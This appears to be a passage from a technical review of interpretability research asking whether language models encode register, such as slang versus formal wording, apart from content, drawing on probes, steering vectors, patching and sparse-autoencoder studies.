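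$$i = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(h_{\text{child}} - h_{\text{kid}}) - (h_{\text{bicycle}} - h_{\text{bike}})\big]$$

The interaction part is zero exactly when the step from *kid* to the more formal *child* equals the step from *bike* to the more formal *bicycle*. This is the same pattern long observed in word vectors, where *woman* minus *man* roughly equals *queen* minus *king*. Real activations will almost always have some interaction, so the two models are the ends of a scale, and an experiment should report how large the interaction part is compared with the register part.

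Trager and colleagues also prove a link between geometry and output. The interaction part of the final vector is perpendicular to $u_{\text{kid}} - u_{\text{child}}$ if and only if content and register affect the odds of *kid* against *child* independently, meaning that the odds are one factor for the content times another for the register. Word probabilities from many different prompts can therefore reveal something about the geometry of the last state, but not about earlier layers. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out the same limit in proofs that models represent concepts as directions. The proofs they discuss assume a vector that goes straight into the unembedding, so they don't support claims about earlier layers.

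An interaction need not be messy. In *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000) modelled letters in different fonts, among other things. Making a letter bold thickens whatever strokes it has, so no single set of pixels could turn every letter bold. Their simpler model represents a style $s$ as a matrix $A^s$ that acts on a content vector $b^c$:

$$y^{sc} = A^s b^c$$

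A font's style changes each letter differently but follows one rule, which can be used to extend the font to letters it lacks. A language model could likewise have a general rule for casualness without having a single direction for it.

Tone gives a particular reason to expect interaction, because an attitude has a target. "The man kicked the cur" and "The lout kicked the dog" both involve a man, a dog, a kick and some contempt. A vector that summarised each sentence by adding up those four ingredients would be the same for both. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that networks instead bind each item to a role, by multiplying every number in the item's vector $f_i$ by every number in the role's vector $r_i$ and adding up the results:

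$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The two sums differ because contempt is bound to the dog in one sentence and to the man in the other. Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with the words as items and subject, verb and object as roles. It accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activations of three language models. They then used the fitted formula to build probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patches that worked about as well as standard ones. Their sentences did not vary in register, but the result shows that all these tools can succeed on a network that binds its concepts together, so their success alone doesn't favour the additive model.

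Register might also be additive within one family of words but not across families. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) found this pattern in 46 networks that turn images into vectors. Within each kind of picture (dots, fingers, handwritten digits or spheres), the change from two to three had a consistent direction in every network. A direction from one kind of picture fitted another kind better than chance in only 46.9% of cases, and in 18.3% for the change from dry to wet objects. The paper points out that text makes a shared concept explicit, since "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" contain the same symbol. But *kid* and *bike* share no symbol that marks them as casual, so register may be more like number in images.

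### Predictions for probes, steering and patching

The two views lead to different expectations for each research tool:

| Tool | Surface-filter view | Joint view |
|---|---|---|
| Formality probe, on words not used to fit it | Works almost as well as on the original words | Works less well the more the new words differ in meaning |
| Probes at successive layers | The next word's concept becomes readable before its register | Both become readable at the same layers |
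| Steering with one formality vector | Shifts all sets of near-synonyms about equally and leaves content alone | Shifts some sets and not others, or changes content as well |
| Patching only the register direction | Turns *kid* into *child* | Has little effect, or changes what the word refers to |
| Patching whole states at successive layers | The concept carries over at earlier layers than the register | Both carry over at the same layers |

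The rows that compare layers test order, and the other three test geometry. A model in either mixed cell of the first table would match the surface-filter view on one set of rows and the joint view on the other.

A probe that detects tone accurately on familiar words fits both views. It only needs the two classes to be separable, which Sonthalia and colleagues distinguish from having a single direction that leads from each member of one class to its counterpart in the other. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the model may represent the distinction in different terms from the probe's labels. Lee and colleagues cite a model trained on the board game Othello, in which probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. Similarly, a probe for "formal" might fail in a model that represents "more formal than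 the text so far".

The prediction about order concerns the register of the word the model is about to write. In a chatty message, a probe may detect casualness at the very first layers because the words already in the message are casual. That would be consistent even with a strict surface filter, since the model could detect the register early and apply it late.

The additive model implies that the steps from *kid* to *child* and from *bike* to *bicycle* point in the same direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences used to compute the vector pointed in more similar directions. But when Braun used different styles of prompt to compute vectors for the same behaviour, the vectors pointed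 in different directions and worked about equally well. A vector that makes text more formal is therefore not necessarily the only direction that does so.

Some changes of content are consistent with tone having a separate direction. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which moving along one attribute's direction leaves causally unrelated attributes unchanged. Casualness and triviality are related in *fib*, which is a casual word for a trivial lie. If a push toward casual language turned *lie* into *fib*, the change in meaning would be due to English vocabulary as much as to the vector. A push that turned *child* into *bicycle* would be much stronger evidence against a separate direction.

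Patching whole states gives the clearest test of whether a model settles content or register first. The experiment copies the state from a run that is about to produce *kid* into a run that is about to produce *bicycle*, at a different layer each time. Copying at an early layer should leave *bicycle* in place, and copying at a late layer should produce *kid*. If the model settles content first, copying at some layers in between should produce *child*, which has the first run's concept and the second run's register. If it settles register first, as Llama 2 did with language, copying at some of those layers should produce *bike*. If it settles both together, the output should switch directly from *bicycle* to *kid*.

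## Where in a model can register be read off?

Researchers can apply a formality probe to the vector of a single word, such as *kid*, or to the vector a model has built by the end of a passage. The formality of a word is easiest to read in the lowest layers, but the style of a passage becomes readable only several layers higher.

### Single words

Researchers found register in word vectors before transformers became standard. The vectors of that period were *static*, meaning each word had one fixed vector, so slang *fire* and literal *fire* shared the same one. GloVe, a widely used set, derives each word's vector from the words that tend to appear near it. In *Discovering Stylistic Variations in Distributional Vector Space Models via Lexical Paraphrases*, Niu and Carpuat (2017) compared the vectors of paraphrases, reasoning that the distances between them would help separate style from meaning.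 They found parts of the space that helped predict a word's formality.

Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023), in *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models’ Embedding Space*, extended the search to transformers, using BERT, RoBERTa and multilingual versions of both. These models learn by filling in missing words and can use the text on either side of the gap. They turn text into vectors, but they don't write from left to right as a chatbot does.

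To represent formality, Lyu and colleagues chose seven pairs of rough paraphrases, among them *yeah* and *yes*, *my dad* and *father*, and *ten years* and *decade*. In each pair they subtracted the vector of the casual expression from that of the formal one, and then they averaged the seven results:

$$d_{\text{formal}} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\big(v_{\text{formal},i} - v_{\text{casual},i}\big)$$

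This is the usual method for making a steering vector, applied to single expressions. The averaging should dilute any differences other than formality, which were considerable. For example, *breathing* and *respiratory* are different parts of speech, and in another pair *jesus* is the formal counterpart of *my gosh*.

The formality score of a new word is the cosine of the angle between its vector and $d_{\text{formal}}$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a phrase or a sentence, Lyu and colleagues averaged the scores of its words. For pairs such as *can* and *are allowed to*, they counted how often the more formal expression scored higher, which would happen about half the time by chance.

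| What the score used | Words and phrases | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (rarer counts as more formal) | 61.0% | 41.4% |
| fastText, static vectors | 61.6% | 45.1% |
| GloVe, static vectors | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| Best single transformer layer | 68.7% (BERT-base, layer 1) | 82.4% (RoBERTa-large, layer 12) |
| Best average of several layers | 67.6% (BERT-large, layers 0–1) | 86.7% (RoBERTa-large, layers 0–23) |

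For words and phrases, the best single layer for detecting formality was layer 0 or layer 1 in all seven transformers. Layer 0 is the embedding, before attention has added information from neighbouring words. Formality was unusual in being clearest this early. Complexity, the difference between *help* and *assist*, became clearer after layer 4.

If formality is clearest in or just above the embedding, the casualness of *kid* is part of the word's own entry, and the model doesn't have to infer it from context. This fits the joint view. But a direction computed from pairs like *my dad* and *father* also ranks expressions unrelated to parents by formality, so the entries for different words seem to share a component. A shared direction that is present from the start fits neither view exactly. The result also covers only words that a model reads, not the word it is about to write.

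As a test for a shared direction, the method is lenient. If the two vectors have the same length, *child* scores higher than *kid* whenever

$$(v_{\text{child}} - v_{\text{kid}})\cdot d_{\text{formal}} > 0$$

To pass this test, the step from *kid* to *child* only has to make an angle of less than 90 degrees with the average step, so a step at 85 degrees would pass. The additive model is stricter and requires all such steps to be the same. GloVe got almost a quarter of the pairs wrong even on this weaker test.

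GloVe's lead over the transformers may be partly an artefact. Lyu and colleagues gave the transformers each word or phrase by itself, unlike the text they learned from. A few dimensions with extreme values also dominate the vectors of such models, making even unrelated words look alike. After a correction for this, the best transformer score rose to 76.6%, one pair short of GloVe in a test set of 367. When phrases were scored by their most formal word instead of the average, the corrected transformers scored higher than GloVe, at 80.9% against 76.0%.

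Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, gave BERT and RoBERTa words in real sentences and averaged each word's vectors over several sentences and the top four layers. They computed a formality direction from five new word pairs, such as *test* and *verify*, and used it to rank 1,274 words that people had rated. The direction put 73% of pairs of rated words in the right order with GloVe, 67% with RoBERTa and 64% with BERT. Word frequency alone put 63% in the right order. A word's formality can therefore still be read off near the top of RoBERTa, but only slightly more accurately than from the word's frequency.

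### Whole passages

Higher layers are more useful for sentences. The best score in the table, 86.7%, came from averaging nearly all of RoBERTa-large's layers. The sentences were informal posts from Yahoo Answers and formal rewrites of them. Schoch and colleagues found that much of the formality in this kind of material comes from the choice of words. GloVe, which has no access to context, scored 82.8%, which is consistent with that finding.

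Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, tested whether a model's vector for a single token carries the style of the text before it. They cut novels into chunks of roughly 10 to 100 tokens, ran each chunk through Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers, and kept only the vector at the last token. A chunk could end anywhere, even in the middle of a word, so the last token by itself reveals little about style. In the first few layers, a probe could hardly distinguish George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. With longer chunks and deeper layers, its accuracy rose above 90%. Depth helps because attention has to carry information about the earlier words to the last position. Four other open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

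It is less clear that the probe was detecting style. A more flexible probe, choosing among 13 novels, was right 75% of the time. It confused books by the same author (6.6% to 45.6%) much more often than books by different authors (1.5% to 3.3%). Sarfati and colleagues take this as evidence of style, because an author's books have different topics. But some authors' books have similar topics. The probe often confused Jane Austen's three novels, which are all about courtship among the English gentry, and rarely confused Herman Melville's two, which are about a whaling voyage and a family scandal.

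Another of their results suggests that the probes may be detecting content. They trained a probe to tell Flaubert from Hugo in French, and it was right 79% of the time on the French text and 82% of the time on English translations of the same two novels. A translation keeps the characters and plot but replaces the author's words. Some aspects of style survive, such as sentence length, but there is no particular reason to think the choice between *kid* and *child* does.

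To control for topic, Sarfati and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, write fiction in a nineteenth-century manner on the same six topics. A linear probe on Llama's activations could still distinguish GPT-4o's stories from GPT-4.1's. This is better evidence that the activations contain something besides topic, although two stories about sailing can have different characters and events.

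Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the style of a passage lies in its words or in their order. Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each chunk, and the probe for Eliot and Woolf remained 97% accurate. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained several language models to identify which of 27 novelists wrote a sentence of 20 to 50 words, and to identify the genre of sentences from another set of novels. When they shuffled the words, Flan-T5-XL, one of the two best models, did worse on both tasks than a simple classifier that ignores word order.

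The two experiments tested different things. Hicke and Mimno trained their model on normal text and tested it on shuffled text. Sarfati and colleagues apparently fitted a new probe to each kind of shuffled text, and the probe only had to separate two books. Vocabulary can be enough to distinguish Eliot from Woolf, even if a model trained on ordinary sentences relies heavily on word order. A probe for register on whole passages may therefore be picking up several features at once, of which word choice is only one.

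Hicke and Mimno also kept one novel by each author out of the training data. On those novels, their two best models reached about 6.5 times chance accuracy, or roughly 24%, compared with over 50% on all the test sentences together. A good part of what looks like an author's style is therefore specific to one book. Memorisation also plays a role. Without any training for the task, Llama-3-8B named the right author for 33% of the sentences and for 88% of those by Dickens, whereas Flan-T5-XL did so for only one sentence in the whole test set.

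In all these experiments the researchers decided beforehand what to look for. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) instead drew the candidates from variation among a model's own answers. They had Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, answer the same prompt 30 times with some randomness. For each answer they averaged the activations in the second-to-last layer, then computed the two directions along which the 30 averages varied most. To find out what a direction represented, they steered the model both ways along it and asked another language model to describe the difference between the resulting texts in one word, such as "formality" or "sarcasm".

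Eight people listed the stylistic controls they would want for each of 20 prompts. Of the labels given to directions in Qwen's activations, 72.8% matched an item on those lists, counting near-synonyms such as *snarkiness* and *sarcasm* as matches. Responses to the same prompt share roughly the same topic, so the largest remaining differences in Qwen's upper layers are often ones that people think of as style. Mallavarapu and Gu repeated the analysis with vectors from a separate sentence encoder instead of Qwen's activations. Only 38.4% of the resulting labels matched, and the directions mostly tracked length and shared vocabulary.

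The method did not work on DeepSeek-7B-Chat, an older model, where only 35.3% of the labels matched because the model's main directions had more to do with formatting. How much style stands out from other variation therefore seems to depend on the model. Mallavarapu and Gu did not control for length or formatting in Qwen either. They also examined only one layer, so their results don't show at which layer these directions first appear.

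### Keeping content from posing as style

Because style and topic are correlated in real text, a probe for formality can succeed by detecting the topic. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, designed a test in which detecting the topic does not help.

Each item in STEL, as they call it, has four sentences. Two of them, the anchors, ask the same thing in different styles: "Are you one of their fans?" and "r u a fan of them or something?" The other two are about something else but differ in style in the same way. In one, a "young physician got an unflattering haircut", and in the other, a "young dr got a bad haircut". The task is to match each haircut sentence with the anchor in the same style. A method that turns sentences into vectors can do this by comparing similarities. With anchors $A_1$ and $A_2$ and sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, it matches $S_1$ with $A_1$ if

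$$\big(1-\text{sim}(A_1,S_1)\big)^2+\big(1-\text{sim}(A_2,S_2)\big)^2 < \big(1-\text{sim}(A_1,S_2)\big)^2+\big(1-\text{sim}(A_2,S_1)\big)^2$$

Knowing that two sentences are about fans and two about a haircut doesn't help, because that is equally true of either match.

There are 815 items for formality, and crowdworkers had to agree on the answer to each. Using BERT's last layer, averaged over the words of a sentence, gave the right answer on 82% of them, while RoBERTa-base gave it on only 63%. Lyu and colleagues had reached 77% with RoBERTa-base's last layer, on sentences from the same section of Yahoo Answers, by measuring along a formality direction instead of comparing whole vectors. The tasks are not identical, but formality is probably present in RoBERTa's vectors and makes up too small a part of them to determine the result when whole vectors are compared.

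STEL results also cast doubt on the text-only baseline in the sampling study. The sentence encoder that Mallavarapu and Gu used for the baseline scored 61% across all types of STEL items, compared with 77% for BERT. Because the encoder captures style so poorly, the baseline was likely to rely on length and vocabulary instead.

By design, STEL doesn't test what happens when style and content compete. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately, using texts by two French writers. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in dozens of styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* reports all kinds of events in the same ironic style. Icard and colleagues took 73 texts from each book. To get the missing combinations of style and content, they had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's versions in Fénéon's style and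 Fénéon's reports in Queneau's many styles.

Icard and colleagues measured how widely each group of texts spread around its centre in 12 embedding models. Varying the topic scattered the texts more than varying the style did in 9 of the models for French and in 11 for English. When the topic stayed the same, style had no consistent effect. For the English bus story, versions in different styles were significantly closer together than versions in one style in six models. The vectors were first compressed to two dimensions, which can distort distances, so the exact counts matter less than the general pattern. Topic is the stronger signal in most of these models, and a probe that can use either topic or style will often use topic.

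Author names are a particularly risky substitute for style labels. One classifier, trained to recognise authors for use in steering, turned out to rely partly on content, and Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, show how large this effect can be. They trained encoders on triples of sentences, each containing a matching pair and an odd one out. In one set of triples, the matching sentences shared a style and the content was controlled. In another, they shared an author. They then tested the encoders on Style-or-Content, in which a sentence with the right style competes with one that has the right content. An ordinary BERT encoder chose the sentence with the right style 91.5% of the time after training on style, but only 27.5% after training on authors. Random guessing would score 50%, so the encoder trained on authors usually preferred content, even though the authors in its training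 data had written about similar topics.

iBERT itself is an attempt to build the separation into the encoder. It gives every token eight *sense vectors*, which don't depend on context, and the vector at position $i$ is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the tokens in the sentence:

$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell=1}^{8}\alpha_{\ell,i,j}\;c(x_j)_\ell$$

Here $c(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of token $x_j$, and context affects only the weights $\alpha$. Researchers can therefore delete one of the eight senses and see which differences between sentences disappear.

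After training on the style triples, the senses had specialised to some extent. One responded to misspellings and missing capitals. Deleting it reduced the distance between such sentences and normal ones by 66% and left other contrasts in style almost unchanged. Deleting the sense for humour, sarcasm and similar kinds of tone reduced the distances for those contrasts by 40%. The sense closest to register, which responded to contractions and the passive, was less distinct. Deleting it reduced the distances for its own contrasts by 26% and for others by 9%. Anand and colleagues suspect that two further senses, which respond to pronouns, verbs and determiners, carry meaning as well as style.

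In iBERT, an encoder built and trained to separate such features, spelling separated from the rest of the sentence more cleanly than register did. When the researchers trained iBERT on authors, its Style-or-Content score fell from about 92% to 8%, even lower than BERT's. The architecture makes separation possible but still needs the right training examples, which is a reason not to assume that ordinary language models separate these features on their own.

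### What a successful probe proves

With enough dimensions, a probe can fit almost anything. Erk and Apidianaki demonstrated this with human ratings of properties such as the size of animals. They fitted a direction $f$ so that each word's vector $w_i$ would reproduce its rating $y_i$, up to a scale $c$ and an offset $b$:

$$w_i \cdot f = c\,y_i + b$$

A linear fit from GloVe vectors to the ratings was perfect, even after the ratings were shuffled so that an ant might be rated larger than a whale. Most categories had only about 50 words, while a GloVe vector has 300 numbers, so the fit had about 50 equations and 300 unknowns. Such a system normally has a solution whatever the ratings are.

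Shuffling the labels in this way is a *control task*. If a probe does as well on nonsense labels as on real ones, its success reflects the probe's flexibility rather than the model's contents. Testing on new words also exposes the problem. On words not used to fit them, Erk and Apidianaki's directions were only slightly better than guessing, for both formality and size. Directions computed from a few word pairs are much less prone to this problem, because nobody adjusts them to match hundreds of labels. For the same reason, the modest 77% in Lyu and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence than a higher score from a flexible classifier would be.

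Testing a probe on new examples guards against overfitting, but the probe may still have learned a property other than the intended one. The 90% for Eliot and Woolf comes from unseen excerpts of the same two novels the probe was trained on, so it could have learned to recognise the village of Raveloe and the streets of London. Hicke and Mimno's test is stricter because it uses novels withheld from training.

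For single words, frequency is the most obvious rival explanation. *Offspring* is both rarer and more formal than *child*, so a direction that represented only rarity would rank the two correctly. In Lyu and colleagues' results for complexity, frequency alone scored 83.2% on words and phrases and the GloVe direction scored 84.8%, so the direction added very little. For formality, the GloVe direction beat frequency by almost 16 points. Frequency cannot explain the results for sentences, where it did worse than chance, presumably because slang and misspellings are also rare. But the formality direction may still partly reflect frequency. Pairs in which the casual word is the rarer one, such as *kiddo* and *child*, would be a better test.

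On STEL, comparing average word length gave 53% accuracy for formality, barely above chance, and 59% for the contrast between simple and complex sentences. Punctuation alone reached 58% for formality. Both cues fall well short of BERT's 82%, although BERT may be combining many small cues of this kind, and detecting informal punctuation is different from detecting an informal word such as "kid".

Even a probe that passes all these checks doesn't show that the model uses the information when it chooses a word. Erk and Apidianaki remark that this limitation matters little to linguists who only want to know what a model has absorbed from human language. It matters a great deal for deciding between the surface-filter view and the joint view, which are claims about how the model arrives at *kid*. Among the experiments on passages, only Mallavarapu and Gu's changed a model's activations while it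 was writing. They did this to label their directions and didn't measure how well the directions controlled the text. Deleting a sense from iBERT changes a sentence's vector, but iBERT doesn't generate text from that vector.

A probe can detect the casual tone of a chatty message from the first layers, so the depth at which a probe succeeds is a poor guide to when the model chooses between *kid* and *child*. The steering method DRESS relies on style-sensitive attention heads, which exist in all layers.

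## Is there a register feature apart from the words that carry it?

If register has a direction of its own, a sparse autoencoder may find a feature that is active on *kid*, *gonna* and the slang use of *fire*, but not on *child*, *going to* and *excellent*. The most direct search so far, which covered a single model, found some features that many slang words share, but far more that are not shared.

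### One word, two uses

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein looked for features of informal register in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT. They chose words with both a slang sense and a literal one, because comparing casual texts with formal ones would have turned up many features for casual vocabulary, such as one for the word *dude*. For example, *fire* is slang in "That movie was straight fire" but literal in a sentence about a big fire in London 300 years ago. The data contain about 8,600 uses of 130 English, 18 Hebrew and 15 Russian words, all in text written by people. GPT-4o-mini labeled many of the uses as slang or literal. In samples that the researchers checked by hand, at least 92% of the uses it labeled slang were slang.

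For each use, they took the residual stream at the word itself, at layers 9 and 20, and passed it through an SAE with 131,072 features. They then scored each feature $i$ by how much more often it was active on slang:

$$\Delta_i = \Pr(i \text{ is active} \mid \text{slang}) - \Pr(i \text{ is active} \mid \text{literal})$$

In English, feature 35440 at layer 20 was active on 60% of slang uses and 8% of literal ones, so it scored 0.52. Here are the scores of three features from that layer, with some of the words that each one promotes when multiplied by the unembedding:

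| Feature | English | Hebrew | Russian | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.28 | dudes, guys, funky, fellas |
| 93521 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.42 | emojis, vibes, swag, coolest |
| 115163 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.38 | stuff, stupid, crazy, gonna |

No single feature detected slang well. When feature 93521 was active, the word was slang 97% of the time, but the feature was active on only 24% of slang uses. Other features were active on more than 85% of slang uses, but also on many literal ones.

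Kialy and colleagues ranked the features by score in each language and compared the three top-100 lists. At layer 9, nine features were on all three lists, 32 were on two and 209 were on only one. At layer 20 the numbers were 10, 30 and 210. To see how much overlap chance would produce, they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times and repeated the ranking. The three lists then had 0.74 features in common on average, and never more than seven. The counts depend on the cutoff, since a feature ranked 99th in English and 101st in Russian counts as English only. Still, the languages clearly share some of these features, though not most of them.

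The shared features also point in somewhat similar directions. At layer 9, the average cosine between two of them was 0.065, which is 4.3 times the typical size of the cosine between a shared feature and a random one. At layer 20 it was 0.152, or 7.8 times the random reference. These ratios are high because the reference is tiny. A cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees, so the ten features are still nearly perpendicular. If $n$ vectors of length one have an average pairwise cosine of $c$, their average cosine with the direction of their mean is

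$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

For the ten features at layer 20, this is 0.49, compared with 0.32 for ten exactly perpendicular vectors. The features are loosely related, not ten versions of a single "casual" direction.

### Turning the shared features up

To test whether these features affect what Gemma writes, Kialy and colleagues averaged the ten directions from layer 20 and used the result as a steering vector, in place of the usual difference between average activations. Gemma completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was", in nine languages and at six steering strengths, from strongly formal to strongly informal. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of every completion, and people rated a sample in four of the languages.

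| Language | Used to find the features | Correlation of push with formality | Agreement of GPT-4o-mini with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Russian | yes | −0.51 | 0.37 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Japanese | no | −0.51 | – |
| Thai | no | −0.50 | – |
| German | no | −0.46 | 0.80 |
| Amharic | no | −0.44 | – |
| Hindi | no | −0.43 | – |
| Georgian | no | −0.33 | – |

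Formality fell in every language as the push became more informal. In the six languages not used to find the features, the average rating fell from 0.55 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of −0.5 means that the strength of the push accounts for about a quarter of the variation in formality, so the effect is clear, but much of the variation comes from the prompt and chance. In English and German, vectors made from ten random features had almost no effect on formality, which rules out the possibility that any large disturbance makes text sound casual to the judge.

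The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a weaker point. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.62 overall, but that figure is based on only 30 completions per language, mostly scored by a single rater. People also disagree about formality. Where the researchers compared raters, agreement was 0.81 for English and 0.62 for Hebrew. For the five languages with a dash in the table, such as Amharic and Thai, the evidence rests on GPT-4o-mini's formality ratings.

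Steering also works with features other than the ten shared ones. In a further test, Kialy and colleagues steered each of the three source languages with features that were in the top 20 for the other two languages but not in its own. At layer 20 the correlations were between −0.72 and −0.77, stronger than with the shared features. So features that hardly distinguish slang from literal uses in English can still make English more casual. One of the features used to steer English was 115163, which promotes *gonna* and *stuff*.

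### What else differs between slang and literal uses

Comparing two uses of the same word controls for the word itself but not for its meaning. Slang *fire* and slang *sick* both mean "excellent", and the most common Russian slang words in the data include those for "bomb", "gun" and "fire", which Russian speakers also use to call something impressive. A feature for enthusiastic praise would therefore score well even if it had nothing to do with register. The steering test does little to rule this out, because most of its openings invite an opinion about a film, a meal or a party, and the judge rated only formality, not enthusiasm.

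Praise probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Feature 35440 promotes *dudes*, *guys* and *fellas*, which are casual words for people that don't praise anyone. And when the researchers pushed Gemma towards formal language after the opening "Yo, that party was", the completion was less casual but still positive. It described the party as a lot of fun and mentioned meeting some interesting people.

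Topic is harder to exclude. The same feature promotes *rappers* and *streetwear*, which are neutral words for things that come up in casual talk. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a study of language models that write by refining a whole text over several passes, shows a similar mixture of register and topic at the formal end of the scale. In one of its models, the SAE feature most typical of formal text promotes *reportedly*, *spokeswoman*, *watchdog* and *commissioner*, and the next promotes *Securities*, *industrial* and *regulatory*. These words come from news and business reporting and would be no use for making a film review more formal.

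The score $\Delta$ can also miss register altogether. One of the literal examples, "I think I better go home before I'm sick", is itself casual. A feature for casual writing in general would be active both there and on slang *sick*, and the two activations would cancel out in the score. That may be why feature 115163 scores zero in English, even though its word list looks more like pure informality than the other two features' lists do.

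The way the score combines different words creates another problem. Suppose *fire* accounted for 30% of the slang uses in a language and 10% of the literal ones. A feature that detected the word *fire* in either sense would score 0.20, enough for third place in Hebrew at layer 20. Each word in the data occurs in both senses, but the two need not be equally frequent. The risk is greatest in Hebrew, where five words make up 78.5% of the slang. Some of the overlap between languages could also come from shared meanings, since the Hebrew and Russian words for "bomb" are both among the five most common slang words.

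Lists of promoted words can't settle which of these explanations is right. About half of the shared features promote recognisably informal words, and the rest promote nothing that a reader could interpret. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found that on average only about 26% of SAE features in Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent group of words. But their test would miss most register features, because it requires the top ten words to be similar in spelling, like *trust*, *distrust* and *mistrust*. A list like *dudes, funky, homie* would fail. They also show how a feature can have an effect without promoting any word, by changing which earlier positions the next layer attends to. Register could plausibly work that way, because the tone of an opening sentence has to influence word choices much later.

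Kialy and colleagues concede that slang and literal uses may differ in meaning, topic, feeling and social attitude. They describe their features as strongly associated with informal register, not as free of content. They consider the demand for a strict separation "conceptually ill-posed" because people express register partly through what they feel and choose to say. This argument is persuasive for *fire*, which means something different as slang, but less so for *kid* and *child* when both refer to the same boy. An SAE study of such pairs would come closer to isolating register. The current study establishes that there is a shared signal for casual, mostly approving talk, along with many features specific to one language.

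### Features for emotion and style

Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, searched for features of emotion and literary style in layer 20 of the same Gemma model and layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. They steered each model with candidate features while it wrote short scenes, and a panel of five language models judged which emotion each scene expressed. They report producing all 27 emotions on a standard list in Llama and 23 in Gemma.

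Most of these emotions came from single features, called naming-gates, that lead the model to put an emotion into words. One in Llama promotes *embarrassment*, *shame* and *humiliation*. Others work less directly. The one for awe promotes *atmospheric* and *feeling*, and the one for horror promotes word endings such as *-lessly* and *-fulness*. But a text can name an emotion without having an emotional tone, as when a police report states neutrally that a witness was embarrassed. These features therefore seem to represent subject matter at least as much as tone.

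A second group of features is closer to style. The writing advice "show, don't tell" means conveying a feeling through physical detail instead of naming it. Presa and Oliveira had both models write 60 scenes, with and without that instruction, and looked for the feature whose activity rose most when the models followed it. When they turned that feature up in Gemma, a scene about a couple breaking up over dinner opened with the clink of silverware and the hiss of a steamer, and it named no emotion. Llama's version is less convincing because it still tells the reader the mood, with a "melancholy veil" and hearts that "weighed heavy".

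The evidence for this change of style is a set of sample passages, and the events in them change too. In Gemma's original version of the dinner the woman stirs her pasta, while in the new one the man pushes his away untouched. When Presa and Oliveira asked Llama about its inner experience with the same feature turned up, it wrote about having a body. They conclude that the feature has two roles depending on the prompt, but it could also be a single feature for physical description.

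The result most relevant to the two views is that combining features in Llama produced joy, which no single feature first tried had done reliably. A feature for excitement added to one for reverent, grateful first-person writing produced joy according to all 15 verdicts (five judges on three texts). A combination of three features, for romance, reverence and showing, produced adoration according to 12 of 15 verdicts. If joy exists in the model only as a sum of simpler parts, that would suggest that tone is made of separable ingredients, as the surface-filter view requires.

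But the finding depends on how the judges are asked. They reached those verdicts by answering a yes-or-no question about one emotion. When they had to pick one emotion from a list of 15, single features were enough for both joy and adoration in Llama, and the three-part recipe for adoration passed on only one text in three. In Gemma, a single feature produced joy, and the kind of recipe that worked in Llama failed for the emotions Presa and Oliveira tried it on.

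The evaluation is thin. Each result rests on two to seven texts, none of them rated by people. Presa and Oliveira tried five recipes for each of the two combined emotions and kept the best. They also raised the steering strength for some emotions after an initial failure. In Gemma, the text for envy was incoherent but passed because it contained words for envy. Presa and Oliveira themselves found and reported that a random feature in Llama produced "confusion" in six of seven texts because the judges gave that label to gibberish.

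They calculate that random judging would give a text the right label only 0.27% of the time. The calculation assumes that the judges guess independently and pick all emotions equally often, which the confusion result contradicts. It also doesn't account for how many features and strengths they tried before one worked. The study gives reasonable evidence that single directions can change the emotional content of a scene, but little evidence about how a model constructs tone.

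### How the dictionary can decide the answer

Even with a perfect contrast between slang and literal uses, an SAE could still give a misleading answer, because its features are not necessarily the model's own. Suppose that a model really does represent the meaning "young human" and casualness as two perpendicular directions of length one, and adds them to get *kid*. A dictionary with a feature for each would describe *kid* with two active features of strength 1. A dictionary with a single feature for casual "young human", pointing halfway between the two, would need only that one, at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Both give a perfect copy, so only the penalty $\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$ distinguishes them:

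| | Separate features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Features needed for 1,000 meanings in 3 registers | 1,003 | 3,000 |
| Active features per word | 2 | 1 |
| Penalty per word | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Combined features have a lower penalty, so training will tend to produce them whenever the dictionary has room. A researcher would then find a *kid* feature but no general casual feature, and might conclude that the joint view is true of the model even if it is false.

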